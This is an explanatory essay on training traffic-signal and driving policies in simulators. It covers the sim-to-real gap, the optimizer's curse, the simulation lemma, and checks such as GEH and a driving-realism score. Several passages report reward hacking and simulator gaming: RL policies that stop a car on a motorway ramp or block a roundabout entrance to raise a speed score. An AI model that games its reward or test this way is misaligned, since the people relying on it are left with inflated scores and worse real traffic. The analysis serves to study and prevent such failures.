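# Fine-tuning traffic decision models on simulation results, and the risk of optimising for the simulator

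## Training on simulated outcomes, and how simulated traffic differs from real traffic

A traffic decision model is a program that takes in traffic measurements and decides things such as which approach to a junction gets the green light, what speed limit a motorway sign shows, or whether an automated car brakes. Engineers often train such models in a simulator. They let the model control simulated traffic, score the results, adjust the model so that high-scoring decisions become more likely, and repeat. Fine-tuning means doing this to a model that already works fairly well, for instance one that first learned to imitate an existing signal plan. Training makes the model good at handling simulated traffic, but how well it handles a real road depends on how closely the simulator matches that road in the situations the model's decisions create. Those situations change as training changes the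 model, so a simulator that was accurate enough at the start may not be accurate enough later.

### The loop at one junction

Suppose a neural network controls the traffic lights at a crossroads with loop detectors (wire coils under the road surface that register vehicles) on all four approaches. Every ten seconds the network picks a phase, which is a set of movements that get green together. The *state* is everything about the traffic that affects what happens next: where each vehicle is, how fast it is going and where it will turn. The network receives only an *observation* of the state, here the detector counts. Its choice of phase is the *action*, and the rule that maps observations to actions, here the network with its current weights, is the *policy*. Each action is followed by a *reward*, a number that scores the last ten seconds. If the reward is minus ten times the number of standing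 vehicles, twelve cars at a red light give a reward of −120 vehicle-seconds.

A simulated hour from start to end is one *rollout*, with 360 decisions and 360 rewards. The sum of the rewards is the *return*, which here comes close to minus the total delay at the junction. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average return as high as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \;\big|\; \pi_\theta \,\big]$$

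Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, and the average runs over many rollouts because traffic arrivals vary between them. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the last reward of the hour has about 70% of the weight of the first.

Jang, Remer and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation to Scaled City*, used that discount factor to train two automated cars to lead lines of ordinary cars onto a roundabout. Their training loop is typical. The simulator passes the state and the reward to the policy, the policy returns an action, and the simulator moves the traffic forward by one step. The training program stores each step as a sample. Once it has enough samples, an optimiser computes new weights, and the next rollouts run with the new policy. They repeated this 100 times with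 20,000 samples each time, which is about 23 days of simulated traffic at one second per step. Then they copied the weights out of the training program and used the network to drive small cars in a 1:25 scale model city, which is the same step as deploying it in full-size cars on a road.

If the twenty-three days of training took place on a real road, people would have to sit in the queues that the bad early policies cause, or in the cars they steer. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, say this is the main reason reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on rewards) stays mostly inside simulators: real data are limited and bad actions have unbearable consequences. Many tasks also need far more than twenty-three days of experience. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated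 and Human Traffic*, cite millions of interactions, and note that recordings of expert driving usually lack the rare cases that matter most for safety. In a simulator, an engineer can stage such cases, for example near-collisions, as often as training requires.

This is a *closed-loop* run, in which the policy's actions change what it observes next. If the policy holds the main road on green for another ten seconds, the next count from the side road is higher. An *open-loop* run has no such feedback. For example, one could feed the policy last Tuesday's detector counts and compare its choices with those of the signal plan used that day, but its choices would not change Tuesday's queues. Open-loop comparison is easy to run, but it misses an important kind of failure, in which a small mistake leads to a slightly unfamiliar queue and the policy handles that queue a little worse, making the next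 one more unfamiliar still.

### Four kinds of simulated traffic

For training, the most telling property of a simulator is which parts of the traffic respond to the policy.

In a *microscopic* simulator every vehicle follows a written rule. The best-known open-source one is SUMO. Learning to control signals takes a great many samples, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *CityFlow*, describe a simulator of the same name that they built for this purpose and put at more than twenty times SUMO's speed. A common rule is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Jang and colleagues used for their human-driven cars. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which that gap is closing:

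$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + \max\left(0,\; vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

The second term in the bracket limits the car to its desired speed $v_0$, and the third reduces its acceleration as the gap shrinks towards the desired gap $s^*$. With their settings ($a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$ m/s² for comfortable acceleration and braking, $T = 1$ s, $s_0 = 2$ m, $v_0 = 30$ m/s, $\delta = 4$), when both cars travel at 10 m/s, the following car's desired gap is 12 m. If the actual gap is 24 m, it accelerates at about 0.74 m/s². At 12 m it roughly holds its speed, and at 6 m it brakes at 3 m/s².

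Simulated drivers react to the policy through the signals and the car in front, but only in ways that the formula contains, and it has no term for a driver looking at a phone. Rahmani and colleagues judge that such rules capture aggregate patterns but represent poorly the variety of individual drivers and how people adapt. Demand often does not react at all. In Jang and colleagues' training runs, new platoons were due every 1.2 minutes, however badly the previous ones had fared. By default, SUMO registers a collision as soon as a gap drops below a vehicle's minimum gap, usually 2.5 m, even if the vehicles do not touch. According to SUMO's documentation, the default response is "teleport", which takes the following car out of its place in the traffic, as no real crash would.

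In *replay*, the other road users move exactly as they did in a recording. The traffic is as realistic as it can be until the policy does something the recorded driver did not do, after which the other road users don't respond. A car behind will drive into an automated car that brakes earlier than the original did. *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving driving policies from cases where a human had to take over, avoids plain replay because a policy trained on it overfits to one particular trajectory, which may make it more dangerous. Replay hardly works at all for a signal policy, since the recorded cars would drive through a light that the policy had just turned red. A common compromise is to start from the recorded scene and then control the vehicles with driver rules. Reactive traffic seems to help, though the measured benefit is modest. In *SimScale* (2025), driving networks trained with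 reactive simulated traffic scored 44.4 and 46.7 on a composite driving score, against 43.7 and 45.6 with non-reactive traffic, and used fewer simulated scenes.

In *self-play*, copies of the policy also drive the other vehicles. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) describes a highway version in which each vehicle earns reward for reaching its goal, making progress and keeping its lane, and loses reward for collisions, hitting the road edge and straying from the expected speed. The vehicles all react to one another, but there is no guarantee that they react as people do. Human driving influences the policy only through the choice of reward terms, and vehicles that trained together may develop habits, such as merging into very tight gaps, that work only among themselves.

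A *world model* is a simulator that uses a network trained on data to predict the next state, or the next camera image, from past ones and an action. In principle, everything in it can react to the policy without anyone writing rules for how, but the reactions can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) ran the world model TrafficBots V1.5 on 4,393 recorded scenes. In one set of runs the model controlled every vehicle, and in another the automated car had to follow its recorded path. Using the real path should, if anything, have made the surrounding traffic more realistic, but in about a quarter of the scenes the realism score dropped by more than 0.05, which is as large as the gap between this model and the best one on the public leaderboard. In one of these scenes, the automated car stops at a yellow light, as it did in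 reality, and the simulated car behind does not react and hits it. Their explanation is that a model trained to move all vehicles together can coordinate their futures to suit one another, and does worse when it does not control one of them. World models also accumulate error, because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction.

### Where simulated and real traffic differ

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) divide the differences between simulated and real traffic into four groups, one for each part of the control loop at the junction. *Sim2Signal* is a benchmark for signal control in which policies train in CityFlow and then run in SUMO, a second simulator that stands in for real traffic. Da and colleagues sort methods for closing the gap in the same way, and *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) applies the scheme to agents built on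 language models.

**Observation.** The policy receives $o = h(s)$, a measurement of the state, and the function $h$ differs between simulator and road. Simulated detectors count perfectly. Hutchins, Ihler and Smyth, cited by Al Rafi and colleagues, followed 2,263 freeway loop detectors for seven months and found that 25% reported nothing, while the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average. A failed detector often reads zero. If fifteen cars are waiting over such a loop, the network at the crossroads receives the same reading as it would from an empty side road and is unlikely to give them green.

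**Action.** The policy requests an action $a$, and the equipment executes $\tilde{a} = g(a)$. In most simulators the two are identical. Many real controllers run a countdown before they change phase, which Al Rafi and colleagues model as a delay of 20 to 60 seconds. If the policy makes a decision every ten seconds, two to six requests are pending at any moment, and the queue may have doubled or cleared by the time the light turns green.

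The **transition** differs when the same state and the same executed action lead to different traffic. For snow, Al Rafi and colleagues cut the vehicles' acceleration from 2.6 to 0.5 m/s² and their normal braking from 4.5 to 1.5 m/s², and lengthen the time gap between cars from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds. They leave the top speed at 13.39 m/s (48 km/h), so vehicles lose time in starting and stopping. This is enough to disrupt a signal plan, because at full acceleration the first car in the queue covers about 100 m in ten seconds of green on a dry road and 25 m in snow.

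The reward used in training may differ from what the road authority cares about. CityFlow, unlike SUMO, cannot compute carbon dioxide emissions. In one of Al Rafi and colleagues' settings, the policy trains without an emissions term, but emissions carry four times the weight of queue length after deployment. Such a policy may keep queues short by making a line of lorries brake and pull away again, and its training reward would not count the fuel they use.

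### A gap, an exploit and a hacked reward

A mismatch is a difference between two environments. It need not cost anything: a simulator that paints every car grey is wrong about the world and harmless for a signal policy that reads loop detectors. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) therefore keeps the difference between environments apart from the difference in one policy's performance, and holds that exact replication of the real world is neither achievable nor necessary. The term *sim-to-real gap* here means the difference in performance. Da and colleagues write it as

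$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

where $\psi$ is the same measure of performance, taken once in the simulator and once on the road. A single number like this can have quite different causes.

Sometimes the mismatch between simulated and real traffic would hurt any policy, even one that was never trained. For example, a fixed timetable that gives each phase thirty seconds will do worse on a snowy morning than a dry-road simulation predicts, and training can't be the cause.

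*Simulator exploitation* comes from the optimisation itself. Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the simulated score, including behaviour that benefits from a simulator error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) points out that a learned simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial transition, which a policy can then learn to visit repeatedly. The paper treats "reality gap" and "simulator exploitation" as two names for one phenomenon, but the example of the timetable in the snow is a reason to distinguish them. In the yellow-light scene, if stopping at yellow leads to a collision from behind in the simulator, training that penalises collisions could teach the policy not to stop.

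*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) covers simulators learned from 10,000 rows of recorded walking, none of which was a fall. In the simulators' predictions, policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes. Under physics, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. A world model of traffic trained on crash-free driving could similarly fail to predict crashes.

*Reward hacking* can occur even when the simulated traffic is entirely correct, because the flaw is in the score. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated cars merging onto a motorway from a ramp. They wanted short commutes but rewarded the policy for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped their car on the ramp so that cars on the motorway never had to slow down for it. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average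 commute. In the version that *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes, the average commute grows without limit because the cars stuck behind never arrive. A flawless simulator would have given the same high score, because blocking a real ramp also speeds up the motorway. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects to the term "reward hacking" because it implies that the agent is at fault, when the agent has correctly optimised a score that people got wrong.

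A bad score and a simulator error can also occur together, as they did in Jang and colleagues' roundabout. With a reward based on speed alone, the policy, in their words, "learns to game the simulator". It used an automated car to block one of the two entrances, and traffic from the other ran extremely fast. The simulator does not register the speed of a vehicle that has not yet entered the network, so the blocked vehicles did not lower the score. One can call this a bad score because it left out people who were waiting, or equally a simulator error because on a real street those people would be in a visible queue, probably across the previous junction. Jang and colleagues fixed the score by subtracting 1.5 for every stationary vehicle and another 1 for every vehicle at or below 0.3 m/s. The blocked vehicles still did not count, but the car blocking them did, and its penalty was larger than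 the speed term's maximum of 1 per step.

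## Why the best policy in a simulator looks better than it is

The blocked roundabout entrance would have looked wrong to anyone watching on a screen, but a simulated score can also be too high when nothing looks odd. The policy with the highest score has usually both handled traffic well and benefited from some error, so on average its score overstates what it can do. Running more simulations removes some of these errors, but not the more dangerous ones.

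### The best of twenty noisy scores

Suppose training at the crossroads has produced 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages, and all 20 have the same true average delay of 30 s per vehicle. An engineer runs each checkpoint a few times in the simulator. Arrivals vary between runs, so each measured average differs from the true one by a random amount, with a standard error of 2 s. The engineer keeps the checkpoint with the lowest measured delay. On average, that measured delay will be about 26.3 s, which is 3.7 s below the checkpoint's true average.

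The 3.7 s is the expected value of the largest of twenty errors. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) shows that the largest of $n$ independent errors, each with cumulative distribution $F$ and density $f$, has the density $n F^{n-1} f$. For normally distributed errors, the mean of that density is 0.85 standard errors with three candidates, 1.54 with ten and 1.87 with twenty. With a standard error of 2 s, twenty candidates therefore give 3.7 s, and a hundred would give only about 5 s.

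Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect. They had decision analysts in mind, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate may be unbiased by itself, but the chosen option will still disappoint on average. The proof takes one line. Write $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ for its estimate, let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate, and let $i'$ be the option that is truly best. Then

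$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}$$

The first step holds because no true value is higher than $v_{i'}$, and the second because no estimate is higher than $\tilde v_{i^*}$. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate for $i'$ is unbiased, so the left-hand side, the disappointment, cannot be negative on average.

Twenty equally good checkpoints are the worst case. If one checkpoint is clearly better than the rest, it will usually win because of its true quality, and its score will be about right, but the differences have to be fairly large. Even for three options whose true values lie one standard error apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives a disappointment of 0.54 standard errors, replacing the 0.22 printed in the original paper.

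The best score is also less inflated on average when the candidates share their errors. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options, each of which the analyst is equally likely to rate too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option is rated too high, and the analyst picks such an option. If the errors always coincide, the chance is 50% and the average disappointment is zero. An engineer can get close to this by running all 20 checkpoints on the same simulated arrivals, so that a quiet hour improves every score alike.

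The simplest remedy is to run the winner again with new random arrivals. Its average will then be near 30 s. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) discusses the same remedy for decisions based on a fixed set of data, where the drawback is that every observation set aside for checking leaves one fewer for making the decision. In a simulator, the remedy takes only more computing time. An engineer can also shrink the error before choosing. A hundred times as many runs per checkpoint would cut the standard error to 0.2 s and the overstatement to about 0.4 s.

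All of this concerns luck in individual runs. An error in the simulator itself is present in every run, including fresh ones.

### A junction where the simulator has the wrong lost time

This example uses invented round numbers. Two streets cross at a junction, and their signals take turns, with one phase for each street. After every change of phase, hardly anyone crosses for a few seconds. According to a publication of the US National Academies, the time lost at the start of a phase comes from drivers' reaction time and acceleration, and the time lost at the end comes from the change interval. In each cycle, or round of both phases, real traffic loses 10 s. The simulated drivers start almost instantly, and their traffic loses only 2 s.

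While the light is green, a queue discharges at 1,800 vehicles an hour, one every two seconds. This is the *saturation flow*. The busier approach on each street carries 630 vehicles an hour, so it needs green for 35% of the time. The two shares add up to $Y = 0.7$. The University of Idaho's *Cycle Length Determination*, a teaching page for traffic engineers, describes Webster's equation as the most common way to find the cycle length with the least delay:

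$$C = \frac{1.5L + 5}{1 - Y}$$

Here $L$ is the lost time per cycle. With the real 10 s, the best cycle is 20/0.3 = 67 s. With the simulator's 2 s it is 8/0.3 = 27 s. (The calculations below use the unrounded 66.7 and 26.7 s.)

The short cycle would fail on the road because too little of it is usable. The junction can serve $1800\,(1 - L/C)$ vehicles an hour on the two critical approaches together, and 1,260 arrive. With a real lost time of 10 s, the cycle must therefore last at least 10/0.3 = 33 s. With a shorter cycle, the queue grows for as long as the demand lasts. At the simulator's optimum, the junction serves 1,125 vehicles an hour, 135 fewer than arrive. After an hour, a driver joining the queue waits about seven minutes. The University of Idaho page recommends rounding the cycle up to the next multiple of five, but even a 30-second cycle would leave the junction 60 vehicles an hour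 short. In the simulator, the 27-second cycle works well because it has capacity for 1,665 vehicles an hour.

Now let training adjust the cycle length, starting from an existing plan of 90 s. To follow both scores, one needs the delay at each cycle length. Webster's delay formula has two main terms, plus a small correction that this example leaves out:

$$d = \frac{C(1-\lambda)^2}{2(1-y)} + \frac{x^2}{2q(1-x)}$$

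An approach has green for a share $\lambda$ of the cycle. It needs a share $y = 0.35$, so it uses a fraction $x = y/\lambda$ of its capacity. Vehicles arrive at $q = 0.175$ per second. The first term is the wait for green if vehicles arrive evenly spaced. The second is the extra queueing caused by uneven arrivals, and it grows without limit as $x$ approaches 1.

| Cycle length | Simulated delay per vehicle | Real delay per vehicle |
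|---|---|---|
| 90 s | 23.2 s | 29.7 s |
| 67 s | 18.9 s | 27.9 s |
| 50 s | 16.0 s | 31.3 s |
| 40 s | 14.4 s | 49.4 s |
| 35 s | 13.6 s | 148 s |
| 27 s | 12.7 s | grows without limit |

From 90 s down to 67 s, simulated and real delay both fall. A road trial at this stage would support the simulator, because delay would have fallen as predicted. Below 67 s, simulated delay keeps falling but real delay rises, slowly at first and then very fast. At 50 s, simulated delay is almost a third lower than at the start, while real delay is slightly higher than under the old plan. The training data doesn't show the turning point, because simulated delay falls smoothly past it.

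An engineer who reruns the 27-second plan a thousand times with fresh arrivals will get 12.7 s again, with a smaller margin of error. The simulator's error affects the choice of plan because it favours short cycles. With a network that picks a phase every ten seconds, it would make frequent switching seem to cause less delay than it does. An error that took five seconds off every delay would leave the ranking of the plans unchanged.

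The real column assumes that vehicles keep leaving at 1,800 an hour however long the green lasts. Researchers for the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describe this as a common assumption that conflicts with some observations. If the flow drops during long greens, the best real cycle is shorter than 67 s, but the 33-second limit stays the same.

### Errors that are right on average

In the example, the simulated lost time was too low. A parameter that is too low as often as too high also does damage, because the errors don't cancel. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) explains why. The paper is about robots, with parameters such as mass and friction, but its argument also holds for lost time.

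Let $\xi$ stand for the uncertain parameters, so that each value of $\xi$ is one version of the world, and let $J(\theta, \xi)$ be the expected return of the policy with weights $\theta$ in that version. The engineer samples $n$ versions, and training maximises the average return over them, $\hat J_n(\theta)$. Muratore and colleagues define the *simulation optimisation bias* as

$$b = \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\max_{\theta} \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J(\theta, \xi)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

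The first term is the optimised policy's score in the simulator, averaged over the samples that the engineer might have drawn. The second is the highest average score that any single policy can achieve across all versions. The bias cannot be negative, by Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, so the average of the maxima is at least as high as the maximum of the averages. This also follows directly from how the policy is chosen. In every sample, the optimised policy scores at least as well as the truly best policy, because training could have chosen that one. Its average score is therefore at least as high as the truly best policy's average score, which is the second term.

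Suppose that drivers at the same junction start more slowly in rain, so the lost time is 6 s on dry days and 14 s on wet days. Half the days are wet, and one fixed cycle has to serve both kinds. An engineer measures the lost time on a single day and uses it in the simulator. The measurement is unbiased, since its average is the correct 10 s. The best simulated delay is 20.8 s if the day was dry and 34.5 s if it was wet, an average of 27.7 s. But the best single cycle for both kinds of day, about 77 s, gives an average delay of 29.6 s. The best simulated delay is therefore 1.9 s lower on average than any single cycle can achieve on the road, because training fits the cycle to only one kind of day.

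Measuring on two randomly chosen days would halve the bias to about 1 s, because half the time the engineer would see one day of each kind. Muratore and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected optimised score never rises as the number of sampled versions grows. This is one reason for *domain randomisation*, varying the simulator's parameters during training.

The policy may do much worse on the road than the bias suggests, because the bias compares the simulated score with the best achievable performance, and the trained policy is usually not the best one. For example, Webster's equation gives a cycle of 47 s for a dry day. On a wet day, that cycle leaves no spare capacity, so even a small surge in arrivals builds a queue that does not clear.

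The optimizer's curse and the simulation optimisation bias follow from the same inequality, but they have different sources of variation, which were the arrivals for the 20 checkpoints and are the simulator's parameters here. They therefore need different remedies. If the simulator's lost time is wrong, measuring it on more days reduces the error, but doing more runs with the same value doesn't.

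Muratore and colleagues call the bias "always positive", which is slightly too strong, because it is zero if the same policy is best in every version, however wrong the parameters are. More importantly, their definition assumes that the sampled versions come from the same distribution as the real conditions. If they don't, a bias near zero is little evidence that the policy will work in reality. For example, if every version had a lost time of 2 s, the formula would give $b = 0$, but the 27-second cycle would still jam the junction.

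### How much a small error can cost

Those examples involve large errors in lost time. When a simulator is almost right, a standard result called the *simulation lemma* limits how much the same policy's return can differ between the simulator and the road. Suppose the rewards are the same in both and lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Then no discounted return can exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Let $P$ be the real distribution of the next state and $\hat P$ the simulated one. The error $\epsilon$ is the largest *total variation distance* between them over all states and actions, where total variation distance is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any one event.

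Write $V(s)$ for the policy's expected return from state $s$ on the road and $\hat V(s)$ for its expected return in the simulator. The immediate reward cancels, and the difference splits into two parts:

$$\hat V(s) - V(s) = \gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\hat V] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[\hat V]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\hat V - V]$$

The first part is the effect of one wrong prediction. At most a share $\epsilon$ of the probability is in the wrong place, and moving it changes the return by at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The second part is the gap that remains one step later, which is at most $\Delta$, the largest gap from any state. This gives $\Delta \le \gamma\epsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$. Solving for $\Delta$:

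$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

*Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023) proves the lemma in this form, with a further term $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards that are wrong by up to $\epsilon_R$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and a simulator that is at most 1% wrong at every step, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99, and the highest possible return is 100. The lemma therefore allows a policy with a perfect simulated score to achieve almost nothing on the road.

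*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps here. An error can occur at any of about 100 steps, and each error can spoil about 100 steps of reward. With the roundabout's $\gamma = 0.999$, the bound is 9,990, although no return can exceed 1,000.

A bound of ten times the possible maximum is obviously loose. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the way the proof adds up errors. It counts a new 1% at every step, even after the simulated and real traffic have already parted ways, and eventually the misplaced probability adds up to more than 100%. Counting only the probability that still agrees, they get

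$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$$

for exact rewards between 0 and 1. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$ this is 49.7 instead of 99, and for $\gamma = 0.999$ it is 909 out of 1,000.

The bound cannot be tightened under the same assumptions, because one example reaches it. In traffic terms, the example is a junction that earns a reward of 1 per step while traffic flows and 0 once it is permanently gridlocked. Each step on the real road carries a 1% risk of gridlock, which the simulator omits. The return is 100 in the simulator but 50.3 on the road. An error of one percentage point makes the return look about twice as high as it is because the error is always in the same direction and its effect is permanent.

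For most simulators, these bounds are a poor guide to the actual gap, because they cover the worst case, and many real errors cancel or concern traffic that clears a minute later. A bound of 99 means that a 1% error is not, by itself, evidence of safety, but it does not mean that a gap near 99 is likely. To guarantee a gap below 5 out of 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$, Lobel and Parr's formula requires an error of about 0.05% or less in every state and for every action. The loss from choosing the wrong policy can be twice the gap, since the simulator may underrate the best policy as well as overrate the chosen one.

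There is also a practical difficulty. Nobody can measure the worst error over all states and actions, because no recording contains them all. What people measure is the average error on recorded traffic, and a small average is much weaker protection. If one follows the gap along the policy's whole path on the road, without taking the worst case at each step, the result is an exact equation:

$$\hat V(s_0) - V(s_0) = \gamma \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P(s,a)}[\hat V] - \mathbb{E}_{P(s,a)}[\hat V]\big)$$

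The weight $d_\pi(s,a)$, which Dann and colleagues call the occupancy measure, is the discounted number of times that the policy meets state $s$ and takes action $a$ on the road. It depends on the policy, so training can change it. If a simulator is completely wrong in 1% of the recorded steps and exact in the rest, its average error is 1% on the recorded data, but 50% for a policy that has learned to spend half its time in the situations it gets wrong.

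*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* also gives a version of the lemma for average errors, which needs an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Fine-tuning tends to increase this term because its purpose is to change the policy. Dann and colleagues conclude that a simulator should be accurate in the situations that capable policies will reach, and they train it against policies optimised to find its largest errors. Other methods, called pessimistic, penalise the policy for leaving the known data.

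The simulator's error at the junction is 8 s of lost time per cycle, whatever the cycle length. That is 9% of the time under the old 90-second plan, which any recordings would come from, and 30% under the 27-second plan. The share rose because training selected a plan with more than three times as many phase changes, not because the simulator became worse at predicting each one.

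## Checking the simulator against real traffic

The 27-second signal plan came from a simulator with one wrong value, the lost time. Whether a check can find such an error before training starts depends on what it compares. Vehicle counts are the easiest to compare but the least relevant to decisions. Individual trajectories are more informative, and how traffic responds to an unfamiliar action is more informative still. The most relevant check is whether policies rank in the same order in the simulator as on the road.

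### Flows and travel times

Traffic engineers usually begin with hourly flows at counting points. Their customary measure is the GEH statistic, after Geoffrey E. Havers, who devised it in the 1970s as a transport planner in London. For a simulated flow $M$ and a counted flow $C$, both in vehicles per hour,

$$\text{GEH} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(M - C)^2}{M + C}}$$

The GEH statistic measures the difference between simulated and counted hourly traffic. It is the square root of 2(S − C)²/(S + C), where S is the number of simulated vehicles and C the number counted. With 1,000 simulated and 900 counted vehicles, it is 3.2. The usual limit is 5, and a common rule is that at least 85% of the counting points should stay under it. The statistic is a compromise between absolute and percentage error, so the same surplus of 11% gives 1.0 on a side street with 90 counted vehicles and 10.3 on a motorway with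 9,000. It is a rule of thumb and does not test statistical significance.

The junction simulator would match real traffic counts perfectly. Under the old 90-second plan, the real junction can serve 1,600 vehicles an hour on its two critical approaches, and only 1,260 arrive. All of them get through, both in the simulator and on the road, so the simulated and observed flows are both 630 vehicles an hour per approach and the GEH is zero. Counts therefore can't show whether the simulator has the right lost time, as long as the queues clear.

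The check is weak even when the queues don't clear. Under the 27-second plan, each real approach would discharge about 562 vehicles an hour, against 630 in the simulator. The GEH is only 2.8, although drivers at the real junction would be waiting seven minutes by the end of the hour.

Travel times are better evidence, because the simulated delay under the old plan is 6.5 s too short. But on a two-minute trip, 6.5 s is only about 5%, which is within a common tolerance of 15%. An engineer who notices the difference may correct it in the wrong place, for example by making the simulated drivers cruise a little more slowly. If this adds 6.5 s to every trip whatever the cycle length, the simulator matches both flows and travel times, but its best cycle is still 27 s. Calibration, the adjustment of parameters until simulated traffic matches measured traffic, has this weakness in general. Quite different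 parameters can reproduce the traffic under one signal plan but produce different results under every other plan.

### Individual trajectories

A recording of individual vehicles would give the lost-time error away, since real drivers at the front of a queue take a moment to move and the simulated ones hardly do. For automated driving, the best-known check of this kind is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest for models that move all the road users in a scene. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, set out how its realism score works. A model simulates 32 continuations of a recorded scene. For each road user, the scoring program computes features such as speed, distance to other road users and distance to the road edge, and sorts the simulated values into 20 bins. It then looks up how often the simulations landed in the bin that contains the real value:

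$$\text{score} = \sum_{d} w_d \left[\,\prod_{(a,t)\in V} \hat P_{d,a}\big(k^*_{d,a,t}\big)\right]^{1/|V|}$$

Here $d$ is a feature with weight $w_d$, $k^*_{d,a,t}$ is the bin containing the real value for road user $a$ at time $t$, and $\hat P_{d,a}$ is the share of simulated values in that bin. The bracket is a geometric mean over $V$, the set of road user and time pairs included in the score. If $V$ had only two pairs, with shares of 0.5 and 0.08, the mean would be 0.2, so real behaviour that the simulations rarely produce lowers the score sharply.

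The shares pool all moments of a rollout. The contest's designers chose this so that a model need not copy the real driver second by second. It also means that a simulated driver who brakes two seconds late can have much the same distribution of speeds as one who brakes in time. Distances to other vehicles will reveal part of the difference, but a policy that must decide when to pull out depends mostly on timing.

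A larger limitation is that the recording contains only what happened after the actions people actually took. An ordinary evaluation, in which the model controls every road user, would have missed the yellow-light failure that Schofield and colleagues found.

### Simulated drivers trained to be realistic

Most simulated drivers of this kind begin by imitating recordings. In closed loop, their small errors add up until some drivers go off the road or into cross-traffic. Developers therefore fine-tune the simulated drivers with the same reinforcement learning they use on decision models.

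In an early example from Waymo in 2024, Peng, Luo and colleagues rewarded simulated road users for staying close to their recorded paths and penalised them for collisions. Ahmadi and colleagues object to rewarding closeness to the recording. If a simulated car gets into a dangerous situation that the real car never faced, returning abruptly to the recorded path may be the least realistic thing it can do.

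The training reward comes from the contest's realism score itself. That score applies to a whole set of rollouts, so to reward each rollout separately, the set is rescored with that rollout left out. The rollout's reward is the average of all these leave-one-out scores minus the score without that rollout. Suppose a set of four rollouts scores 0.78 without the first, second or third, and 0.74 without the fourth. The average is 0.77, so the reward is +0.03 for the fourth rollout and −0.01 for each of the others. A separate penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

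This raised the score of the underlying model, SMART-tiny, from 0.7824 to 0.7867 on the contest's private test scenes. The next best entry in the comparison scored 0.7861. On the validation scenes, the score rose from 0.7804 to 0.7830, with a standard error of about 0.0003. If the standard error on the test scenes is similar, the improvement over SMART-tiny is real, but the lead over the next best entry could easily be chance.

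Before models were trained on the realism score, a high score was evidence of realistic driving in general, because a model could hardly reach it any other way. After such training, a high score is mainly evidence that the training worked, so it is a weaker guide to how much more realistic the traffic is. Private test scenes rule out memorised answers, but the same formula scores them, so any fault in it, such as its tolerance of bad timing, remains. The over-optimised signal plan had the same problem with simulated delay.

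Measures outside the reward are therefore more informative. One of them, the average distance between the real trajectories and the closest simulated ones, got slightly worse, rising from 1.302 to 1.315 m. This is only limited evidence that the model sacrificed realism for a higher score, because the distance grew under every reward that Ahmadi and colleagues tried. It reached 1.320 m even under a reward that directly favoured a small distance. Perhaps fine-tuning makes the rollouts more alike, so fewer come near the real path by luck. The team calls the score a proxy and suspects that its levelling off may partly reflect flaws in the metric.

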